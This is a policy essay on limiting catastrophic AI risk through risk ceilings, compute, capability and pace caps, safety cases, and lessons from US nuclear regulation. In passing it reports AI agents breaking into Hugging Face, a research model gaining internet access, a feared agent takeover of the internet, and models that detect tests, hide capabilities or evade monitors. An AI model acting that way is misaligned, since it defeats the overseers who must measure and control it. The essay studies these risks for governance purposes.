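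Russell argues that if people accept a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion (quoted in Whitworth, 2025, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*). He concludes that current AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which implies a yearly risk of about 0.1%. Some insiders put the risk higher. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimated a chance above 10% that AI causes human extinction within the next decade (cited in Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). Spread evenly, that is at least 1% a year, or more than a million times Russell's limit.

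Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million a year is less extreme than it may seem. It is 80 to 800 times looser than the figure from the British disaster limit, and it makes extinction only 10 to 100 times less acceptable than a meltdown, which might kill few people. Its weakness is that no existing method could show that an advanced model's risk was that low.

The AI Futures Project's example of a limit on existential risk is 1% a month for each company, or about 11% a year. That is over ten million times the upper end of Russell's range. The figures differ so much because Russell asks what risk people should have to tolerate, while the project sought a limit that would reduce the risk and still keep the United States ahead of China. A government would have to choose between these aims before setting a limit.

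*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Deepika Raman and colleagues at Berkeley, recommends instead that developers and regulators should, at a minimum, aim to identify "substantial" increases in marginal risk, meaning more than detectable ones. It also warns against using every available model as the baseline, since many widespread models lack adequate safeguards. A test based on detection suits harms that evaluators can measure in experiments, but it is too lenient for harms that are hard to count, such as the cost of cybercrime.

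### Who may decide?

People who can't avoid a risk have a strong claim to help decide how large it may be. In Whitworth's interview, Russell asks what gives developers the right to risk human extinction "without asking us". Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that private companies must not decide alone what is "safe enough". Food and drug manufacturers don't make the final decision on whether their own products are safe, and they want governments, universities and civil society to help set AI thresholds as well as check compliance. NDTV reports that Russell has also urged governments to set an acceptable level for each type of consequence.

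Experts surveyed by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative broadly share this view about who should decide. Of the 379 experts invited, 166 took part, and they generally agreed that several groups should set thresholds together, instead of companies or governments alone. They also wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and governments could enforce, but they reached no consensus on how to justify any particular threshold. Most of the invitations went to an OECD network of AI specialists, so the results don't represent public opinion.

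No survey appears to have asked a representative sample of the public what yearly chance of an AI catastrophe they would accept. Surveys usually ask instead how likely a catastrophe is, and the answers depend heavily on who responds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that AI researchers in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, while the audience at a Harvard event gave about 50% beforehand.

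Consent can't mean giving everyone a veto, because a single objector could then stop any power station. Delay also affects people who haven't agreed to it, including patients who might have lived if AI had found a treatment sooner. It would be more workable for a publicly accountable body to set the risk ceiling openly, after hearing from those at risk. The developer would then have to show that it stays within the ceiling, as *Affirmative safety* (2024) says manufacturers must in mature high-risk industries.

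A national parliament has a better claim to set the ceiling than a company's board does, but its claim is incomplete because an engineered pandemic could kill people in countries that had no vote on the ceiling and received few of the benefits. Fairness may also require extra protection for some groups, beyond a limit on total risk. American oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

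Experts can tell legislators what a proposed ceiling would cost and whether anyone could verify that developers meet it, but they have no special authority on how to weigh present benefits against the lives of future generations. If legislators choose a ceiling so low that no developer can demonstrate compliance, they have effectively banned the models it covers, and they should defend that ban openly.

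## Could capability, compute or pace be capped instead of risk?

Nobody can directly measure the risk from a frontier model, but a company can count the operations used to train it, test what it can do and record when it is deployed. In late 2026, company leaders and researchers proposed limits on these quantities, much as regulators cap emissions of a polluting gas rather than the illness it causes.

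Such a cap would also prevent some offsetting. Under a fixed capability cap, for example, the imagined company couldn't respond to a better filter by training a model that knows more biology. But use may still grow, because a cap on capability or compute doesn't limit how many people use the model.

### Compute

Suppose a law forbids anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation, through better data, model designs and training methods. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that these gains in efficiency amount to about sixfold a year. After *t* years, a training run at the legal limit is then worth

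10²⁶ × 6ᵗ

operations at the original efficiency. The same computation does 6 times as much after one year and 36 times as much after two. To hold capability still, legislators would have to cut the cap to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. The last figure is below the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

Legislators could write a schedule for lowering the compute limit into the law, but they would need to know how fast training efficiency will improve. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of the public datasets and published methods of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods 3.7 times. If those gains multiply, they come to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. The rate inside frontier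 companies may well be higher, since the experiment used at most 10¹⁹ operations, relied on public methods and covered only the first stage of training. If legislators planned for 1.9-fold yearly gains and the real rate was sixfold, then after two years a training run at the limit would be equivalent to one with about ten times the compute they intended.

A fixed cap of 10²⁶ training operations might already be too loose. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company used fewer operations than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that outsiders had usually overestimated the computation behind Anthropic's models. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, the count includes later stages of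 training as well as the first. A commenter on the post noted that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10²⁶.

The post called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. Suppose 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, train a model with 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, then after two years about 280 of those chips could train an equally capable model in the same time, and inspectors would have far more trouble finding them.

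*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's computing power that it may use to make AI more capable. An ordinary compute cap weakens as research finds ways to get more capability from the same computing power. The proposed limit would slow that research, because testing new methods also takes computing power. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by a year.

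Companies would log how they used every hour of chip time, and independent auditors would check the logs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. But a limit would give companies a reason to mislabel their work. Dean and Larsen (2026) argue in a supplement to their proposal that basic audits wouldn't withstand this pressure, and that stronger ones could keep the error to about 6%.

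Auditors would also need to agree on which work makes models more capable. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) suggests a definition that errs towards including too much, because companies could exploit any omission.

The proposal could also increase AI use. In its example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% to 19% of its computation and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. If the imagined company did the same and attracted enough users to fill the extra capacity, it could answer 2.7 times as many queries. The risk of misuse would rise by the same factor unless its safeguards improved.

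### Capability

A limit on capability avoids the problem of algorithmic progress because it applies to what a model can do, however the developer achieved it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026) proposes such limits for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They also want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

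Their argument for a limit is that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. Better safeguards against misuse wouldn't address this concern, so it is a reason to limit capability itself.

The two principles leave the limit undefined. They lack a first level, a scale for comparing AI with people, a test of whether safeguards are sufficient and a judge to apply that test. Defining such a scale is difficult because a model can outperform every expert at one task and do worse than a novice at another. Someone would also have to decide whether to compare the model with one person or with a large organisation that has its own AI tools.

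OpenAI expects the limits to loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows. A developer could then use each safety gain to justify a more capable model, as company policies that tie capability thresholds to safeguards already allow. Downes (2026) dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the essay. That criticism goes too far if developers agree on a demanding first limit and an outsider decides when they may pass it. Still, OpenAI's proposal would only slow developers from offsetting safety gains with more capable models, whereas a fixed cap on capability would stop them.

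A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested measuring progress by a model's loss in pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. The loss, often expressed as perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts. Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to go below a certain loss until they reach a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. The limits could also draw on other measurements.

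Losses aren't directly comparable between companies' models. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but…*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces, called tokens, than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a 1 in 16 chance. One treats the word as a single token, while the other splits it into two tokens and gives each a 1 in 4 chance. The second model's loss per token is half as large, although it predicts the word no better. A regulator could fix this by measuring loss per word on a shared set of texts.

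It is harder to account for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success. Kaplan used Anthropic's capability index to compare OpenAI models, and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the results. If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have worked like this:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | Result |
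|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 | Permitted |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 | Barred |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 | Permitted |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 | Permitted |

The limit would have barred GPT-4.5 and permitted two more capable models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* notes that the scores are only roughly comparable because the tests used different settings. But three generations of Claude Sonnet show the same pattern. Their losses are nearly identical, while their scores are 130, 133 and 140.

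A limit on loss might also change how companies train. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, relays Anthropic's concern that companies would rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and use the time to find better training methods. Companies could cheat, too. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable and still have an infinite loss, because it assigns zero probability to any text that contains a Z. Auditors would easily notice this, but they might miss a subtler trick.

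Larsen and his co-authors still favour the limit, provided a reasonable third party applies it, because developers could start with an imperfect standard and improve it. They also think further training alone may be enough to turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, the limit would come too late to prevent the development they fear most.

Kaplan prefers to combine measures of a model's abilities after all its training, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These track the danger more closely than loss does, but they are harder to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A cap on tested capability also gives developers a reason to test less thoroughly, and a model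 that recognises a test may hide what it can do.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) recommends laws that require stronger safeguards and limits on AI research as AI systems do more of it on their own, while preserving research that people direct. Legislators would also give governments authority in advance to act on other dangerous capabilities. Officials could start by demanding information and tests, and go as far as restricting a developer's access to computing power.

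An outright ban on a capability would prevent offsetting more firmly than OpenAI's evolving limits, because developers could not get an exception by adding safeguards. Microsoft treats whether to put the most dangerous capabilities off-limits as a question for evidence-based debate. A ban would be easiest to enforce against a specific activity, such as letting models train their successors without human approval. A ban on knowledge with both medical and military uses would be much harder to define.

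### Pace

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to improve their models more slowly, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation. Second, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

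He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies and governments in democracies agree to limit the rate of progress, and that they try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He believed that delaying critical capabilities by even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation that includes a speed limit. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve future frontier models. The wait would initially be perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. Better safeguards wouldn't shorten it. The agency would have to define "significantly", or a company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements.

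Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which it may lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). It also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", according to Constantin's *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026), and more than 100 employees moved to safety work.

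A waiting period slows research by less than its length, because researchers continue to use the previous model. Suppose a new model would make research 10% faster. During a 60-day wait, a company does work that would have taken about 55 days with the new model, so it loses about 5 days. If the new model would make research twice as fast, the company loses 30 days. A wait therefore slows research most when each model greatly speeds up work on the next, which is the situation Amodei wants to prevent. The losses also add up over successive models.

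Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of the effects. A wait of 60 to 90 days for every improved model would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about 2 and 4 weeks, respectively. Anthropic's postponed pretraining run would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The six-week postponement may be expensive for Anthropic, but its other research continues in the meantime.

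Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Both delays are well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain. The longer wait adds slightly less delay per day of waiting, so a one-year delay would probably require a wait of six months or more. These figures depend on one group's assumptions about how AI speeds up research, and nobody has yet tested them against a real waiting period.

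A company can also build up research progress during a delay and apply it once the delay ends. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year and a company postpones a run for six months without slowing its research, the same number of operations will achieve about 2.4 times as much when the run starts. Larsen and his co-authors point out that nearly every method of slowing AI has this problem. A delay still helps if the benefit of the extra time outweighs the harm from the faster progress that follows.

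OpenAI's pause from September 20 to October 1 had a different purpose, which was to give the company time to strengthen a safeguard. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. It resumed with no live internet access for frontier training, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The pause did not limit how quickly OpenAI could advance afterwards.

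### Who should set the pace?

Lifland supports waiting periods but wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, Lifland would resume development but go as slowly as possible without falling behind. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

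Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long safety research will take. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. If Lifland is right, a few months' delay is useful mainly because it gives time to negotiate that agreement.

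Other critics object to letting companies set the pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race by racing to superintelligence itself, and that the safety standards Anthropic hopes they will copy are still "woefully inadequate". Lifland would let the government block models even though risk is hard to assess, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

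Many people inside the companies also doubt that voluntary restraint is enough. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which described intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI progress. Anthropic's 14-day wait could help test one of those tools, but the company can abandon it at any time.

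### Dangerous models under a cap

A model can comply with any of these caps and still be dangerous. The imagined company's risk would rise if it gained users or removed its safeguards, although neither would change the model's capability or training compute. A compute cap could allow a small model trained specifically on pathogen data while barring a huge but harmless weather model.

A cap can also block a model that poses little risk in its intended use, such as one that only the two hundred vetted vaccine researchers could query. A regulator could grant exceptions, but would then have to judge the risk of each case, which the cap was supposed to make unnecessary.

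Legislators need some estimate of risk to set a cap. If they set a capability limit too high, every developer could comply and still pose an unacceptable risk, and inspections would not reveal the problem. But legislators would make that estimate once for the whole industry, so a company couldn't get a larger model approved by submitting a more optimistic forecast.

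## Can a ceiling and required safeguards be combined?

American nuclear regulators have combined required safeguards with numerical risk limits since the 1980s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the country's power reactors under a legal standard of "reasonable assurance of adequate protection". For decades, plants met this standard partly by following detailed rules for their type of reactor, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024).

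One such rule requires protection against any single failure. If a cooling pipe breaks, the emergency system must get water to the core even if one of its own pumps, valves or generators also fails. Plants must also keep several barriers between the radioactive fuel and the outside world. An early NRC text lists sealed metal tubes around the fuel, a sealed steel cooling system and a containment building. A plant needs these protections no matter how small its calculated risk is, so they are safeguard requirements.

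Engineers traditionally design such protections against a fixed list of serious accidents. The list leaves out rarer accidents in which several systems fail together and the core melts. To study those, the NRC uses probabilistic risk assessment, which traces the sequences of failures that could damage the core and adds up their probabilities.

### A goal of one-thousandth of ordinary risk

In 1986, the NRC adopted safety goals under which people should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from nuclear plants, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported. According to an NRC staff paper, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident for people near a plant should not exceed 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. Their risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. At American death rates of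 the time, these limits were about 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million a year. Many people in the industry had asked for 1% rather than 0.1%.

The NRC uses two intermediate benchmarks because calculating how many cancers a faulty valve might cause is hard. The chance of core damage should be below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The chance of a large early release, in which radioactive material escapes before people nearby can get away, should be below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. A plant that meets both benchmarks also meets the goals if a neighbour's chance of prompt death in a large early release is below 5% and the chance of fatal cancer after core damage is below 2%.

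These benchmarks are looser than a risk ceiling. The staff paper notes that the 1986 policy "was not a regulation", and a plant above a benchmark doesn't automatically have to close. The benchmarks also apply to each reactor separately, so 100 reactors at the core-damage benchmark would together have about a 1% chance of a core-damage accident each year.

### Adding and dropping safeguards

The NRC uses risk calculations to decide whether existing plants need new safeguards. It estimates how much a proposed rule would reduce the chance of an accident, and uses its safety goals to help judge whether the reduction is worth the cost. It doesn't consider cost if the safeguard is necessary for adequate protection.

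Plants can also use the calculations to ask for looser requirements, such as less frequent tests of a pump. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) sets out how staff judge these requests:

| Increase in the yearly chance of core damage | NRC's approach |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Considers the request without requiring a calculation of the total, unless there are signs that the total is well above 1 in 10,000 |
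| Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 | Considers the request only if the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider the request |

The limits for large early releases are ten times stricter. Suppose a plant with a yearly core-damage risk of 5 in 100,000 wants to test its emergency pumps less often, which would add 3 in a million to that risk. The NRC would consider the request, but not if the plant's risk were already 2 in 10,000.

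A nuclear plant can get a change approved only if the calculated increase in risk is small. It must also keep adequate safety margins, multiple barriers and defences against common causes of failure, and monitor the effects of the change. For example, an operator couldn't get approval to remove the containment building just by calculating that the core would almost never melt.

The NRC considered a more lenient system in which plants could drop any measure that wasn't necessary for adequate protection and did little to reduce risk. It chose the stricter one because the calculations are uncertain and new safety problems keep emerging, even in a mature industry. Some failure rates are imprecise, and experts disagree about how to model human behaviour. Analysts have no method of calculating how other influences, such as how well a company runs its plant, affect risk. Required safeguards offer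 some protection against accidents that the analysis missed.

Required safeguards work only if the regulator enforces them. *UCS's Standard for Nuclear Power Safety*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, said that nearly four dozen operating reactors had never met fire rules that the NRC adopted in 1981.

### Do the calculations match the accident record?

In 1975, the US government's Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Four years later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American power reactors had accumulated about 500 reactor-years by then, so if the study's figure was right, the chance of a melt by that point was about 2.5%.

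No other large American power reactor has melted since, and the total is now about 5,000 reactor-years. One accident in that time suggests a rate of 1 in 5,000, four times the study's estimate. But an estimate based on a single accident is very uncertain, and the 95% interval runs from about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900, which includes both the study's figure and the NRC's benchmark.

Worldwide, five large power reactors have had severe core melts in about 20,000 reactor-years: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. At the NRC's benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, we would expect two, and the chance of five or more would be about 5%. But a single tsunami caused all three melts at Fukushima. If they count as one accident, the total is three, and the chance of three or more is about 32%.

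People also disagree about whether old accidents are relevant to today's plants. Defenders of the calculations point out that the United States never licensed a power reactor of Chernobyl's type, and that plants improved after each accident. Sceptics reply that the accidents exposed causes that earlier analyses had missed or underestimated, such as operators at Three Mile Island cutting back the emergency cooling. Leaving out each accident once its cause had been fixed would make any industry's record look good.

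Calculations of accident risk can also differ widely for similar plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists compared Watts Bar and Sequoyah, two plants in Tennessee with the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that Watts Bar was about 13 times as likely as Sequoyah to have an accident, but recalculation reduced this to twice as likely. The group also found that a backup shutdown system in plants designed by General Electric had been much less reliable in practice than in theory.

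The accident record is therefore too short to confirm the calculations or to show that they are badly wrong. It does support the NRC's decision not to accept a low risk estimate in place of a physical safeguard. AI regulators have even less evidence to check their estimates against.

### Using a ceiling to set the thresholds

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed their own way to combine a ceiling with required safeguards, citing American nuclear regulation as a precedent. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable. Analysts would then model how an AI system could cause harm, and work out which capabilities would push the risk over the limit and which safeguards would bring it back down. The company would base its decisions mainly on the resulting capability thresholds.

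For the imagined release of a model with dangerous biological knowledge, officials might first set a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year. Analysts estimate that releasing it publicly without safeguards would carry a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year. Safeguards would have to remove 90% of that risk to meet the ceiling, and officials might require 95% to allow for error. Inspectors would test the model's knowledge and its safeguards, without estimating the risk of every release.

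Koessler and her co-authors preferred this indirect use because capability tests were much less uncertain than risk estimates. A common limit would still make safeguards more consistent. Without one, a company might unknowingly accept far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. Estimating likelihood could also show that some thresholds are too strict, because companies tended to consider only whether a capability could cause great harm, not how likely that harm was.

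They also wanted risk estimates as a backup in case the capability thresholds were badly set or out of date. A company whose estimate exceeded the limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. They expected the estimates to play a larger part in decisions as their reliability improved.

Later research doesn't justify that larger part for catastrophic risks. SaferAI's cybercrime models broke the problem into steps that others can examine, but human and simulated experts could still differ tenfold on how much AI added to the risk. Forecasts of human-caused epidemics varied even more. These errors also affect any capability threshold that analysts derive from a risk estimate.

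The argument for relying on capability thresholds has also weakened since 2024. Anthropic found that passing quick biology tests no longer showed whether a model was dangerous, and some models can now detect when evaluators are testing them. Capability tests are probably still more reliable than estimates of the yearly risk of catastrophe, but the difference may be smaller than Koessler and her co-authors assumed.

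### Requiring minimum safeguards under a ceiling

A regulator could instead require certain safeguards for every dangerous model and also limit the total risk. The imagined company would need filters, secure weights and outside testing, and its estimated risk would have to stay below 1 in 10,000. Meeting one requirement wouldn't exempt it from the other. Output floors in banking similarly limit what a bank can gain from a low risk estimate.

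The regulator could borrow the nuclear rule on single failures by requiring that the failure of one safeguard never be enough to cause a catastrophe. If a filter missed a dangerous request, for example, a separate monitor should have a good chance of catching it. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI describes layers of protection that extend from research to public release, including isolated test environments, blocking and monitoring.

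Extra safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a filter and a monitor each miss 5% of dangerous requests. If their failures are independent, only 0.25% of dangerous requests get past both. If a fifth of the requests that get past the filter use a trick that also works on the monitor, at least 1% get past both. Such a shared weakness could easily arise if a company built the filter and monitor from the same model.

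The NRC also applies its risk limits more strictly when a company judges its own changes. When NRC staff decide on a request, they treat the limits as approximate because they can weigh other evidence. But a plant that approves its own changes has to ask the NRC to decide if a result is above the limits. AI companies usually judge their own releases, using vaguer standards such as "sufficiently minimized" risk.

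### Requiring a safety case

A safety case makes the developer responsible for showing that its system is safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties each safety case to a particular setting, so a case for giving a model to two hundred researchers wouldn't cover a public release.

The argument could include both a ceiling and safeguards. The imagined company might claim that its model's yearly risk will stay below 1 in 10,000 if users send no more than five billion queries. It would support this claim with evidence about how many people try to misuse the model, how often the filter stops them and how well the company protects the weights. But a safety case can also rest on a claim that risk is "acceptable", which sets no clear limit.

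The developer must also decide what the argument covers. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers draw a boundary around the system they assess. The boundary has to be wide enough to include the risks that the designer should address, but not so wide that the designer has to argue about things it can't control. Safety engineers' arguments also usually concern intended use, whereas a safety case for the imagined model would have to cover misuse by attackers.

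In its September 2026 guidelines, OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges the difficulty of making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Bu (卜), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes the procedure proposed for each training run's safety document:

- The document covers the model's training, its isolation from other systems and the monitoring of its behaviour.
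- A member of another team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws, and the training team has to respond.
- Senior leaders review the case, and each of them can veto the run.
- Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time.
- If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts a plan to pause every affected run.

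The dissenting report and the individual vetoes make it harder for a team to ignore an inconvenient result. But the reviewers all work for OpenAI, and the guidelines as Bu describes them don't include a numerical limit on risk.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements under great pressure to let development continue. Companies might then carry on as dangerously as before, but with the reviewers' approval. Westover would first slow AI research directly, for example by barring companies from using models less than six months old to do that research.

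Westover also objects that blocking dangerous releases doesn't stop anyone from stealing a company's methods or unreleased models. This objection applies less to OpenAI's guidelines, which apply from training onward. The concern about judgement is harder to answer, because a well-organised argument can still depend on a guess. A safety case can at least let reviewers see where the guess is and reject the case if it depends too heavily on it.

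### Ten times the safety and ten times the use

Suppose the imagined company improves its safeguards so that 0.5% of serious attempts to misuse the model get past them, down from 5%. It now wants to serve 50 billion queries a year instead of five billion. If attempts also increase tenfold, the best estimate of the yearly risk stays at 1 in 20,000.

| Design | Can the company expand with the better safeguards? | Could it expand with the old safeguards? | What triggers a new assessment? |
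|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling used to set thresholds | Yes | Yes, unless the thresholds specify a scale | A more capable model or a change to the thresholds |
| Minimum safeguards under a ceiling | Yes, if the limit applies to the best estimate | No, because the best estimate would be 1 in 2,000 | Growth beyond the approved scale, weaker safeguards or a more capable model |
| Safety case | Yes, if reviewers accept a revised case | Not if the case promises to stay below 1 in 10,000 | Any change in the stated conditions, or evidence against the argument |

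When officials use a risk ceiling only to set thresholds, they assume a scale of use that may soon be wrong. Koessler and her co-authors recognise that the number of malicious users affects risk, but a threshold based only on a model's abilities doesn't account for that number. Officials could fix this by specifying how much use each threshold allows.

If minimum safeguards are combined with a ceiling, the best estimate of the risk, 1 in 20,000, is within the ceiling. But the average of the possible values and the upper end of the range both exceed it, as they would have for the original release.

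The NRC's approach to small changes offers a way to judge the expansion without relying entirely on these uncertain totals. Its core-damage limits allow an increase of up to 1% of the benchmark without a calculation of the total, and up to 10% if the total is below the benchmark. If an AI regulator applied the same percentages to a ceiling of 1 in 10,000, the results would be:

- If the safeguards are at least 9.8 times better, the added risk is small enough for the regulator to consider the request without a calculation of the total.
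- If they are between 8.3 and 9.8 times better, the company must also show that its total risk is below the ceiling.
- If they are less than 8.3 times better, the regulator normally refuses the request.

An 8.3-fold improvement means at most 0.6% of attempts get through. If the true rate is 0.5%, testers would need roughly 15,000 independent attempts to show with 95% confidence that it is no higher than 0.6%, assuming they already knew the old rate. Testing this is much easier than measuring the yearly chance of a catastrophe. These calculations still use the company's starting estimate of 1 in 20,000. If the starting risk were ten times higher, the same shortfall in the safeguards would add ten times as much risk.

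The tests also have to represent what attackers will do. Suppose a fifth of the original risk came from a method that the improved safeguards don't address, such as spreading a dangerous question across several accounts. That part of the risk would grow tenfold while the rest stayed the same. The total would rise to about 1 in 7,100, above the ceiling, even though the safeguards had improved tenfold against every attack in the tests.

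A safety case for five billion queries wouldn't cover 50 billion, so the company would have to revise it before expanding. Reviewers could reuse evidence about the security of the weights, but they should ask whether the new users are more likely to misuse the model. The company would also have to revise the case if someone found a new way past the safeguards, even if the number of users stayed the same. Long notes that safety engineers continue this work until a system is retired.

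### Does combining the rules combine their weaknesses?

Combining a ceiling with required safeguards usually adds cost, because the company has to both install the safeguards and estimate the remaining risk. The NRC expected its combination to save some money by identifying requirements that did little for safety. AI regulators have few old requirements to remove, so they should expect smaller savings at first. Risk estimates would also need repeating more often, since a developer may replace a model within months while a reactor can run for decades. A regulator could limit the cost by requiring full estimates only for models above a capability threshold.

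A combination is also as rigid as required safeguards alone. The two hundred vetted vaccine researchers still couldn't use an unfiltered model, however low its risk. The regulator could allow a different safeguard, such as strict control over who has access, but it would then have to judge whether the replacement was good enough.

Whether the weaknesses of the two rules add up depends on how the regulator combines them. Suppose a safeguard inspection and a risk estimate each miss 20% of dangerous releases and wrongly block 10% of safe ones, and their errors are independent:

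| Rule for approval | Dangerous releases approved | Safe releases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Pass either check | 36% | 1% |
| Pass one chosen check | 20% | 10% |
| Pass both checks | 4% | 19% |

If a company can release a model either because its estimated risk is low or because it has the required safeguards, a single mistake can let a dangerous model through. Requiring both prevents this, but it blocks nearly twice as many safe releases as a single check does. That may be justified for a model that could contribute to mass deaths, but may not be for one that could cause only minor losses.

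The benefit shrinks if both checks rely on the same evidence. If a model gives worse answers on a biology test than it could, inspectors may require too few safeguards and analysts may underestimate its risk. In the worst case, the two checks always miss the same releases, and 20% of dangerous releases still get through. To get the protection of two checks, a regulator therefore needs separate evidence for each. It could test the safeguards through attacks by outside experts, and estimate the risk from trials with human participants and records of real misuse.
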